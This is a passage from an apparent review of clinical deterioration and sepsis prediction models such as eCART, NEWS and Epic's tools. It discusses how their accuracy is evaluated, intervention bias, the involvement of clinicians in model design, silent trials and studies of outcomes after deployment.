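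Some of the same people worked on the Connecticut comparison, led by Dana Edelson, one of eCART's developers. According to the trade publication Inside Precision Medicine, it compared six scores, and eCART came first with an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.829 for NEWS and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index. A hospital that switched from NEWS, a free paper score, to Epic's index would have moved to a model that ranked its patients' risk slightly less accurately.

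### How treatment distorts the comparison

All of these studies use records from hospitals where staff were trying to prevent the outcome. When treatment works, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, and this intervention bias can make one score appear better than another.

Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate without help. The hospital's current score flags 80 of them, and prompt treatment prevents 40 of those 80 from deteriorating. The records then show 60 deteriorations, of which the score had flagged 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%. Suppose the hospital then tests an equally good new model on the same records, and it flags 80% of the patients the old score caught and 80% of those it missed. Because nobody acted on the new model's warnings, it flags 48 of the 60 recorded deteriorations and keeps its sensitivity of 80%. The new model appears clearly better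 only because treatment prompted by the old score prevented 40 deteriorations.

In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that ignoring an existing warning system can produce such paradoxical results. They suggest training models to recognise when a patient enters a state of risk, whatever happens afterwards.

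The bias can also favor the score in use. If a NEWS of 7 brings a critical care doctor to the bedside and the doctor moves the patient to intensive care, a study that counts transfers as deteriorations counts this as a correct prediction. Because acting on a score can partly cause the outcome it predicts, readers can't correct a published AUC just by adding a few points for the score in use.

The Danish researchers tried to reduce the problem with propensity score weighting. This method generally uses patient records to estimate how likely each patient was to get treatment, then gives more weight to untreated patients who resembled the treated ones. The weighted group represents patients in a hospital where nobody intervened. The method can adjust only for recorded reasons for treatment. If a nurse called a doctor because a patient looked grey, but wrote down only the pulse, the weighting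 will not account for the patient's colour.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, many without testing it on their own patients. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

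Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains part of the gap. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

Later tests mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models did worse in outside studies than in the company's own, and that the results varied widely. According to TechTarget, the review covered 22 studies of the sepsis model and Epic's other tools at 34 sites, and the pooled AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs for the sepsis model in individual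 studies range from 0.47 to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses gradient boosting. Each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For the comparison, the team set each system's cutoff so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

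| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median length of visit (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second version beat the first in every system. The first version's AUC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold, because the cutoffs show that a score of 20 means something different in Michigan than at Emory, even after local adjustment.

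In the positive predictive values, a patient counts as a success if the score crossed the cutoff at any time before sepsis began. After a single high score, the chance that sepsis would start within four hours was only 2% to 4%. The evaluation also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system.

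Doctors were already receiving the new version's alerts during the study, which may have inflated its measured performance. The definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. However, Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals near Boston without letting clinicians see it. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 for the definition they had trained it on, 0.94 for the one used in American quality reporting and 0.85 for the one public health agencies use. At a cutoff that caught 82% of cases under the first definition, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis, so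 staff would have assessed almost nine patients for each real case.

In about two-thirds of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They are fairly easy to distinguish from seriously ill patients, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The same effect may help explain why the model scored highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of the visits lasted about five hours or less.

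As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The evidence for updating is strong for organisations on the first version, because both versions run in the same record system and the newer one was better everywhere Wong's team looked. The evidence is weaker that a hospital with no sepsis model should install one. A model with a low AUC can still be useful, though. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients got antibiotics sooner, and went home earlier, when their doctors received the model's alerts.

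### Models that learn what clinicians suspect

A model trained on hospital records can predict well by detecting that a clinician is already worried. If a doctor orders a lactate test at three in the morning, the order is a sign that the patient looks ill, whatever the result. A model that uses such orders may warn doctors about problems they already suspect.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from ordinary data leakage, in which a model learns from facts recorded only after the time of the prediction. The lactate order is already in the record when the model runs, so checking the timestamps will not reveal a problem. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that saw only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no blood results, vital signs or notes, did almost as well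 as published models with access to the full record.

Such a model can still help sort patients whom staff have already begun to investigate, but it will be less useful for patients nobody has noticed, or in a hospital that orders fewer tests. The eCARTv5 developers seem to have had a related concern. They let lactate and blood gas results expire after 24 hours, reasoning that doctors tend to order these tests only for patients who are already deteriorating.

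Researchers can check for this problem by discarding every prediction made after the first sign of clinical suspicion. In one study of the first Epic Sepsis Model, the AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before sepsis began, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment. This suggests that the model's predictions were of almost no use to doctors who didn't already suspect sepsis.

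The second version does better on this test, though the results differ. Wong and colleagues found that the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The model typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not fall when they stopped counting predictions at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order.

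Yang and colleagues warn against treating such a fall as a direct measure of how much the model relied on clinicians, because excluding the later predictions also changes which patients remain. An order is also a late sign of suspicion. A nurse may have been uneasy for an hour before anyone ordered anything, and may have measured the patient's pulse more often as a result.

### Adding nurses' judgement on purpose

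If signs of clinicians' worry predict deterioration, a score could include that worry explicitly, as the one tested in the later CONCERN trial did by using nurses' charting patterns. Two studies that asked nurses directly about their worry reached opposite conclusions.

*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) reports on 313 patients on six wards of a Belgian hospital. Nurses rated nine signs, such as restlessness, a change in skin colour or a staring gaze, from absent to very present. Within 24 hours, ten patients died, needed an emergency resuscitation call or had an unplanned move to intensive care. A rating of 5 or more flagged 31 patients, including nine of these ten. A NEWS of 5 or more flagged 11 patients, including three of the ten. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit works out at about 25 per 1,000 patients for the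 nurses' scale and 8 for NEWS.

These striking figures depend on ten patients. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to almost 100% for nine out of ten, and 7% to 65% for three out of ten. Nurses filled in the scale when they had time or were worried, so the sample may not be typical of the wards. Nurses could also influence the outcome, because a worried nurse calls for help, and the team that comes may move the patient to intensive care. The researchers had developed the scale themselves.

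A Chicago team that also has a stake in the result found the opposite. In *Data vs. Intuition*, Edelson, Carey and colleagues analysed 14,265 ward patients from 2019 to 2021. When eCART rated a patient as high risk, the nurse chose one of two labels, "stable/expected" or "managing instability". Patients labelled "managing instability" deteriorated more often (12.1%, against 7.0%), but adding the nurse's label to eCART lowered its AUC from 0.78 to 0.75. The label alone had an AUC of 0.56.

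The study may have understated the value of the nurses' judgment in two ways. Nurses gave their opinion only after eCART had flagged a patient, so they could not identify patients the model had missed. They also had to choose between two labels, which discards most of what a nurse might know. The fall in AUC is odd, because a formula fitted to this many patients should be able to give a useless label a weight close to zero. The fall may reflect how the team combined the labels with the eCART score rather than what the nurses knew.

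The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. The Belgian nurses recorded specific signs at the bedside, most of which NEWS leaves out, while the Chicago nurses gave an overall judgment of patients a computer had already selected. Edelson and colleagues suggest testing more graded measures of intuition.

Clinicians' judgement also limits what an accurate score can add. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial of RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score for emergency patients. Its AUC of 0.84 exceeded that of the standard scores and at least matched that of clinicians' answers to questions about their intuition. Clinicians who saw the score changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients.

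## How clinicians take part in building a model

Before developers fit a formula, they can ask clinicians what they would do differently if they knew a patient's risk. The answers may show that a model would change as few decisions as RISKINDEX did. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, reports that staff handled so much information that they were sceptical of any new risk figure. They were unlikely to use one unless it came in time to act on and predicted something they could not easily predict themselves.

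Clinicians can influence a model at several steps between the first idea and the first live alert. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto handles these steps in PREDICT, a programme that began in 2023 and builds models from patient records. The paper does not report how the models affected patients, so it shows how a hospital can organise the work but provides little evidence on whether the work benefits patients.

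A hypothetical hospital has 100 patients on four general wards. On an average day, two of the patients deteriorate, and the hospital wants a model to warn its staff.

### The decision to support

The hospital's data scientists propose to predict death before discharge, because the records contain every death. The ward staff reply that they would do nothing differently for a patient with a 20% risk of dying during the stay. Some patients look unwell but don't yet score high enough on NEWS2 for an emergency call, and the staff find it hard to decide which of them need an extra visit from a critical-care nurse. The data scientists decide instead to predict deterioration within 12 hours, so that the nurse can visit before a patient deteriorates.

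In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers decide what problem they are addressing, who will use the model, at what point in a patient's care, and what the user should then do, all before choosing any data. Si and colleagues contrast QRISK3, a heart-risk score that leads to well-tested preventive treatment, with a model that predicts psychosis. Even an accurate psychosis model might prevent few cases, because there are few effective ways to prevent the illness, but it could still help with planning care.

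PREDICT takes on a project only if the outcome is important, fairly common and measurable in the records, and if knowing a patient's risk would change their care. One accepted project predicts vomiting in children with cancer. Doctors often don't follow the guidelines on anti-sickness drugs, so staff can respond to a high risk by changing the child's treatment to match the guidelines.

The programme first asked clinicians to describe their ideas on a standard form. Many knew too little about machine learning to fill it in usefully, so a data scientist now completes it with them. Each project also needs a clinical champion, a clinician who gives time to it and makes sure colleagues are willing to receive and act on the predictions.

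### The outcome label

The label is the event in the records that a model learns to predict. A label that looks sensible in a database may still be useless on the ward. One PREDICT project set out to predict which heart patients would die or have a transplant. The team learned from the data, though a cardiologist could have told them, that every transplant patient had first joined a waiting list, so staff would already know who was likely to have one. They changed the label to death or joining the list.

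In the invented hospital, the data scientists suggest a label that combines death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care and a new need for oxygen. The doctors remove transfers that surgeons had planned, which the eCARTv5 study could not do. They also remove patients receiving end-of-life care, for whom nobody would call the critical-care nurse. The ward nurses object to including oxygen. Eight patients a day start on it, compared with two a day who have one of the serious events, so four-fifths of the events in the label would be ones that nurses usually manage themselves. A model trained on that label could have a high AUC and still miss most of the patients the project is for.

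Published models have the same weakness. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of lung problems around the time of surgery. Where developers combined several complications in one label, common findings such as small areas of collapsed lung on an X-ray dominated the label, and rare, dangerous ones such as a clot in the lung contributed very little. Eight studies of low blood oxygen used cutoffs ranging from below 90%, which calls for treatment, to below 95%, which is at most an early warning. Two models with the same name could therefore predict quite different events.

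Clinicians can't remove every fault from a label. Transfer to intensive care, for example, depends partly on how many beds are free, and intervention bias remains no matter who chooses the outcome.

### Inputs and their timing

Electronic records often hold both the time a nurse measured a vital sign and the time she entered it. Yan and colleagues recommend using the entry time, because a live model can't use a reading until someone enters it. Suppose a nurse measures a blood pressure of 92 at 14:00 and enters it at 14:50. If developers test a model on measurement times, it will appear to give its warning at 14:00, 50 minutes earlier than it could on the ward. The gap may be longest for the sickest patients, since their nurses are busy at the bedside. Ward nurses know about these delays, but someone who sees only the finished table may not.

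Clinicians can also identify information missing from a score. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that use an automated early warning score called Q-ADDS. The clinicians wanted to see the patient's illnesses, medicines and earlier readings beside the score. For example, doctors treating septic shock may expect low blood pressure for several hours. The doctors also said a nurse's concern mattered more to them than the score.

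Some inputs that clinicians want don't exist in usable form. PsyMetRiC predicts heart and metabolic risk in young people with psychosis. Its developers wanted to include insulin resistance, but clinics don't routinely measure it, so the developers used two blood fats, triglycerides and HDL cholesterol, as a proxy. In the invented hospital, the nurses ask for the patient's usual readings and a record of their own concern. The data scientists can calculate the usual readings from earlier measurements, but nobody has been recording concern. The team leaves it out of the first version because nurses would have to fill in another box and the team would have to wait months for enough data.

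A doctor suggests using lactate results, but a colleague warns that the model might then learn from doctors' suspicion of sepsis, as the first Epic Sepsis Model seems to have done.

### The alert threshold

Someone has to decide how high the model's predicted probability must be to trigger an alert. Yan and colleagues show clinicians what would happen at several thresholds. Their illustration covers 930 cases over ten months. The monthly figures and percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

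| How the team sets the threshold | Alerts per month | Alerts that are correct | Outcomes caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim for one correct alert in two | 7 | 54% | 19% |
| Aim for one correct alert in three | 52 | 31% | 79% |
| Maximise Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity) | 49 | 31% | 75% |

The best alert threshold depends on how staff will respond to each alert. If each alert about a patient's risk of death leads to a visit from a palliative care specialist, and specialists are scarce, the team might accept a threshold that produces seven alerts a month and misses most of the patients. If the patient's own doctors first check who needs the specialist, 49 alerts a month may be manageable, but those doctors then do the extra work. A data scientist working alone might well choose the threshold using Youden's index, which doesn't account for how many staff are available.

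*From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for a model in intensive care, goes further and suggests that staff agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit calculates each patient's score six times a day, or 120 scores in total. If 5% of scores trigger an alert and 20% of alerts are correct, staff get six alerts a day, about five of them false. If staff will accept only two a day, with at least one in three correct, the alert rate can be no more than 1.7%. Setting the budget first makes it harder for a team to justify a noisy model after a year's work on it. But staff may not know what they can tolerate until they see real figures, so there is a case for setting a budget first and reviewing it once those figures are available.

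The invented hospital has one critical-care nurse with time for six extra visits a day, or 60 in ten days. In that time, 20 patients deteriorate. At a low threshold, the model produces 160 alerts and catches 16 of these patients. At a higher one, it produces 60 alerts and catches 12. The staff choose the higher threshold, knowing that it misses four more patients. Their choice also has the higher net benefit at a threshold probability of 5%, with 9.5 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 8.4. If the hospital hired a second nurse, the staff might reconsider, since the nurses could respond to more of the alerts.

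A single threshold can also work less well for some groups of patients than for others. PREDICT's data scientists compare the model's results by age, sex, language and neighbourhood income, and review the comparisons with the clinical champion. A model usually can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so they rely on the champion to help decide which differences matter most for how the model will be used.

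### What the alert looks like and who gets it

The doctors in Brisbane found the Q-ADDS points arbitrary and preferred the probability of a particular event. The nurses were less keen on probabilities and wanted to know what to do at each score. Blythe and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects their jobs, because nurses receive the alerts and doctors respond to them. A design team that consulted only doctors could easily produce a display that nurses, who see it first, find unhelpful.

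In the interviews, some clinicians also feared that a suggested diagnosis would give them tunnel vision. Blythe and colleagues recommend not showing one until someone has examined the patient.

Designers can deliver a prediction in several ways. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the most common kind of alert in live use is a pop-up window that staff must acknowledge before they can continue. Pop-ups get attention but interrupt work and can cause alert fatigue. A score shown on the chart doesn't interrupt work but is easy to overlook. Software can also put high-risk patients on a worklist, offer the doctor a ready-made set of orders, or page a particular team.

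Who receives a prediction matters as much as its format. The larger Brisbane hospital, with just over 1,000 beds, had about 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, roughly 410 a day. Another alert to the same ward nurses would have competed with those. When a prediction isn't urgent, PREDICT usually emails it to one person who coordinates the response. Pharmacists, for example, get a list of the children at high risk of vomiting. The programme also writes the recommended response with the staff who will carry it out.

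The invented hospital puts its alerts on a worklist for the critical-care nurse. Ward nurses can see on the chart that she is coming and what to check before she arrives, and doctors can open a second screen with the probability and the recent trend. A pop-up for all ward staff would have been simpler to build, but nurses with ten patients each would have had to pass on a message that the software could send directly.

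### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients and stores its alerts where the staff treating those patients can't see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. A silent trial avoids intervention bias from the new model, because predictions that staff don't see can't affect the results, but it doesn't avoid bias from scores already in use.

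A model can fail this test after doing well on stored records. *The silent trial* reports that the AUC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was blocked, and in the format of the images. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data.

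The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. At two deteriorations a day, the invented hospital needs 50 days to reach 100, the recommended minimum for external validation. In the first ten days, the model produces 90 alerts instead of the expected 60. The critical-care nurse reads the older alerts and sees that a third are for patients just back from surgery, whose epidural pain relief has lowered their blood pressure. The software had recorded the low pressures correctly, but someone who knew the ward had to explain them. The team adds epidurals to the model's inputs and starts the trial again.

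At PREDICT, the clinical team decides whether a model has done well enough in the silent trial to go live. No one on the ward receives alerts during a silent trial, so it can't show how staff will respond to them. Hospitals have little formal guidance on these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that researchers have paid them less attention than tests on stored data or formal clinical studies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that terms and reporting vary widely. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, says that silent trials should become mandatory.

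### Levels of involvement and the plan for PsyMetRiC

Clinicians can take part in all these steps and still have little power over the result. Si and colleagues distinguish three levels of involvement. In consultation, people give feedback or advice. In collaboration, they work with the developers throughout, and the developers systematically take their input into account. In co-production, they are equal partners who share ownership of the design, implementation and evaluation. Co-design is similar to co-production but covers only the design.

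The Royal College of Physicians consulted national organisations by sending them its draft of NEWS. The staff of the invented hospital collaborate, since they change the label and choose the threshold but don't own the project.

Si and colleagues choose whom to involve according to the tool's purpose. PsyMetRiC is meant to help clinicians and patients discuss risk and choose treatment together, so their plan involves close collaboration with patients and carers as well as clinicians, starting at the planning stage. The plan includes a logic model, a diagram that links the project's resources and activities to the short-term and long-term results the developers expect. For an automatic sepsis alert in a hospital, they would prioritise clinicians, computing staff and the managers responsible for safety and oversight. Si and Perry, another of the reviewers, helped to develop PsyMetRiC. The review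 presents the plan as a template but does not test whether it led to more use.

They also argue that earlier and more intensive engagement might have prevented CanRisk from taking longer than a family doctor's appointment. This is possible, but clinicians did try a prototype of CanRisk. By then its developers already had the BOADICEA model, which uses many inputs, and feedback on a website could do little to reduce them. The example supports involving clinicians before developers choose the inputs, which is a more specific recommendation than involving more clinicians.

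### Methods of involving clinicians

Interviews work best in the early steps, when the team needs to learn which decisions are difficult and what information staff rely on. Blythe and colleagues asked clinicians to talk through how they manage a deteriorating patient. This brought out details that a list of questions about software might have missed. Observation can reveal what people don't think to mention, as it did with the Danish nurses who handed measurements to students.

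Workshops bring different professions together to decide matters such as the score's threshold. A doctor can hear why nurses object to a proposal, but the most confident people can dominate the discussion. Si and colleagues suggest setting ground rules and having a facilitator who encourages everyone to contribute, or holding separate meetings for each profession.

Clinicians can take part by testing a prototype. Zmudzki, Smeets and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support for Interdisciplinary Multimodal Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain Treatment*, tried one on 17 patients referred to a Dutch pain clinic. The model made seven predictions for each patient, which were hard to take in together, so the team added summaries such as "positive", "mixed" or "negative" and a rating of how accurate the predictions were likely to be. They report that clinicians found the profiles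 helpful in 15 of the 17 assessments. However, in 14 of those 15 the profile was consistent with the clinician's own assessment, so it may not have helped much.

In a simulation, staff use the tool on invented or past cases while the developers watch. Experts can also check a batch of predictions for obvious errors before any patient is at risk. A clinical champion helps at every stage by bringing the right colleagues to each meeting and answering questions between meetings, but the developers may end up listening to no other clinician.

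### What the guidelines ask for

Developers have little guidance on how to involve clinicians. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising data-driven decision support tools. Nine made no recommendations about clinicians. The other 23 mostly covered clinicians as users, with recommendations on matters such as training and ease of use. Far fewer covered them as experts who could improve the model. The table shows what the frameworks recommend about clinicians as experts in each phase.

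| Phase | Recommended contribution from clinical experts |
| --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | Early clinical input (four frameworks) |
| Preparing the data | None |
| Developing the model | Help with choosing variables (two); advice on the consequences of the model's output (one) |
| Validating the model | Panels of experts probably set the standard for a correct answer (two) |
| Building the software | Joint work with technical staff on design and testing (one) |
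| Testing in simulation | Checking predictions and explanations for errors (two) |
| Testing on patients | Explaining the setting of the trial (one) |
| Introducing the tool | General support for clinical input (one) |
| Monitoring after launch | None |

Nine frameworks gave advice on data preparation without mentioning clinicians. This gap is the hardest to justify, since clinicians know how their colleagues record diagnoses and why one hospital's codes differ from another's. Only three frameworks covered monitoring. British and American government bodies recommend involving practitioners throughout, but only in general terms. Developers can meet NICE's standards for digital tools by showing that relevant practitioners took part in design, development or testing, or merely that they support the tool's use.

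None of the formal reporting guidelines requires expert clinical input. They list what researchers should report in a paper, and Evans and colleagues worry that developers also treat them as instructions for doing the work. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main checklist for studies that build or validate a prediction model. It has 27 items. Researchers should describe the model's purpose and intended users, give their reasons for choosing the outcome, and say how they chose the predictors and when staff measured them. They should also explain any threshold and state how much expertise users need.

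These items cover most of the decisions in the invented hospital, but a team could complete all of them without speaking to a nurse. TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to describe how patients and the public took part, or to state that they did not, but it has no matching item for clinicians. Adding one would be a small change and would make it much easier to study whether clinicians' involvement makes a difference.

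*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which applies to the first small studies in which a tool affects real care. Under DECIDE-AI, users count as study participants alongside patients, and researchers should report who the users were, what training they had, how easy they found the tool, and when and why they departed from its advice. It omits trust and interpretability because there was no accepted way to measure either. Like TRIPOD+AI, it sets a minimum for reporting and does not cover how to run a project.

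### Patients' part in the work

Involving patients is a separate task from involving clinicians, because patients know different things, such as whether they want to know their risk and how a doctor should explain it. Si and colleagues note that risk figures can cause anxiety, and that patients may have little influence over scores that software calculates and nobody discusses with them. The kidney study's researchers learned that patients did not understand how doctors would use the model in their care, and took this into account when they designed the display. Patients have a stronger claim to a say in a tool like PsyMetRiC, which they will look at with their doctor, than in who receives a ward alert at night.

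### Costs and objections

The most obvious difficulty in involving clinicians is the time it takes. The 15 interviews in Brisbane lasted 42 minutes on average, about ten and a half hours in total, but recruitment took 13 months, partly because of the pandemic. Ten hours is little compared with the work of building a model, but getting a nurse away from a busy ward is harder, and the wards whose staff have the least time may be the ones where an unworkable alert would do the most damage. Si and colleagues acknowledge that genuine co-production is rare and takes a lot of resources. They cite evidence linking it to better research, but this may be because well-funded teams are better at both.

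Developers who ask clinicians to comment only on a finished design can still claim their support, so limited involvement can look better than it is. Si and colleagues warn that people may see consultation on its own as tokenism. One way to check whether clinicians had any influence is to ask what the developers changed as a result of their comments. In the invented hospital, those changes would include the outcome, the inputs and the threshold.

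Senior doctors may also end up speaking for everyone. They are easier for developers to find and more used to committees, and a junior nurse may not contradict a consultant in a meeting. The committee that wrote NEWS included nurses, but they were senior too. Meeting each group separately reduces this problem but takes more staff time, and someone still has to decide when the groups disagree. Evans and colleagues add that practitioners differ by specialty and experience, so a team that consults the wrong ones may miss what the model's users need.

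The most serious objection is that clinicians' preferences can make a model less accurate. Experts misjudged normal breathing rates when they set the points for early scores, and the separate oxygen scale in NEWS2 slightly worsened its predictions. But a measured loss of accuracy isn't always real. When a nurse persuades developers to use entry times instead of measurement times, the AUC on stored records may fall because the earlier figure relied on readings that the live model would not have had. If clinicians ask for a change that might really reduce accuracy, such as dropping an input they distrust, the developers can fit the model with and without it and show them how many more patients the changed model would miss with the same number of alerts.

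## Before-and-after studies of models in live use

Once a model is live, researchers can study how staff respond to it and what happens to patients. Many run a before-and-after study, which is inexpensive because the hospital already keeps the records. But a fall in deaths after a launch can have many causes besides the model, a problem shared by most studies of NEWS and patient outcomes. Hospitals have run before-and-after studies on models that clinicians helped build and on the Epic Deterioration Index, which came ready-made with their records software.

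### A ready-made index in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health, a large hospital group in New Jersey, bought the index from an outside supplier, but its own staff decided how to use it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in February 2023 the group set up a committee from several professions to test the index at its main teaching hospital. The committee checked how often alerts went off and whether they were for the right patients. It found the system too sensitive, adjusted it, and divided the scores into green, yellow and red bands, with red starting at 60.

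The committee also chose to send the red alerts to the phones of the rapid response team instead of to the patient's own doctor or nurse, to spare ward staff the extra work and avoid delays. Each message gives the main reason for the score. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, adds that the software holds back an alert if the patient is already getting intensive care, is receiving only comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

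A pilot began in May 2023. Three more hospitals, whose rapid response teams had different kinds of staff, tried the system later that year, and the whole hospital group had it by March 2024. When doctors raised concerns, the group stated in a guideline that the index supports their judgement and does not replace it.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results in July, when the journal NEJM AI published the study. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Deaths among them fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch, and the share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. More than 60% of high-risk stays still had no rapid response call, though the rules for holding back alerts may explain some of these.

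After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers estimated that the odds of death fell by 18%. The unadjusted fall was 24%, which suggests that the later patients were slightly less ill to begin with. The adjusted estimate amounts to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, and calls reached about 12 more stays per 100. If the extra calls explained the whole reduction, roughly one in four of them would have prevented a death, which would be a remarkably high success rate for a bedside visit.

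Other factors probably helped. The team may have been quicker to reach some patients who would have had a call anyway. The researchers also credit staff education and greater awareness of deterioration. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

Alternatively, the later group may have contained more patients with mild illness. The index relies on what staff record, and the hospitals were still moving to Epic's records system during the launch. If nurses began to record vital signs more often, the software would detect more brief abnormal readings, and more patients would reach a score of 60. Suppose 331 milder cases, with a 5% risk of death, were added to every 1,000 patients in the original group. The death rate would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% even if no lives were saved. Risk adjustment should remove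 much of this effect, but it can't remove differences that the records don't capture.

The group was also promoting the index before its evaluation was complete. Six months after the full launch, the group estimated that the index had saved about 100 lives, but it was still checking whether the result was statistically significant. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer, told Becker's that early results had helped persuade staff to support the index. Such enthusiasm may improve care in ways that have little to do with the score.

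### Patients on either side of a threshold

At Stanford Hospital, the same index alerts the patient's own nurse and doctor at a score of 65. Researchers estimated the alert's effect with a regression discontinuity study, which compares patients just below that threshold with patients just above it. A patient who scores 64 is almost as ill as one who scores 65, and the only difference may be a slightly faster pulse, but only the second patient's staff get the alert. This comparison is less affected by other changes over time than a before-and-after comparison.

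The researchers plot the outcome against the score and fit one line to the patients below the threshold and another to those above it. In an invented example with a threshold of 65, the risk of an emergency rises with the score. At the threshold, the line for patients below it reaches 40%, and the line for those above it starts at 30%. Nothing about the patients' health should make the risk drop suddenly there, so the 10-percentage-point gap is the estimated effect of the alert and the response to it.

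This reasoning fails if some other treatment also starts at a score of 65, or if staff can push a patient's score across that threshold. The second problem is unlikely for an automatic score with 31 inputs. The researchers also checked for abrupt changes in patients' recorded characteristics at the threshold and found none.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applies this method to four general medical wards from January 2021 to November 2022. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had scores close enough to the alert threshold of 65 for the main analysis. The alert reduced the share who had a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The estimate applies only to patients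 with scores near 65, and the effect may be quite different for a patient who scores 85.

The choice of outcome makes the result harder to interpret. In New Jersey, a rise in rapid response calls was a sign that the system was working, whereas the Stanford study counted each call as a bad outcome. Once Stanford's alert brings in a doctor, a nurse has less reason to call the rapid response team, so calls could fall even if just as many patients deteriorated. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who summarised the study for The Hospitalist, points out that deaths did not fall, but the study had so few patients near the threshold that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

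### Nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in Northern California, does not show ward staff the alerts from its Advance Alert Monitor. This regression formula estimates every hour how likely a patient is to die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. The developers fitted it to 649,418 hospital stays, using blood tests, vital signs, other illnesses and the length of the stay so far.

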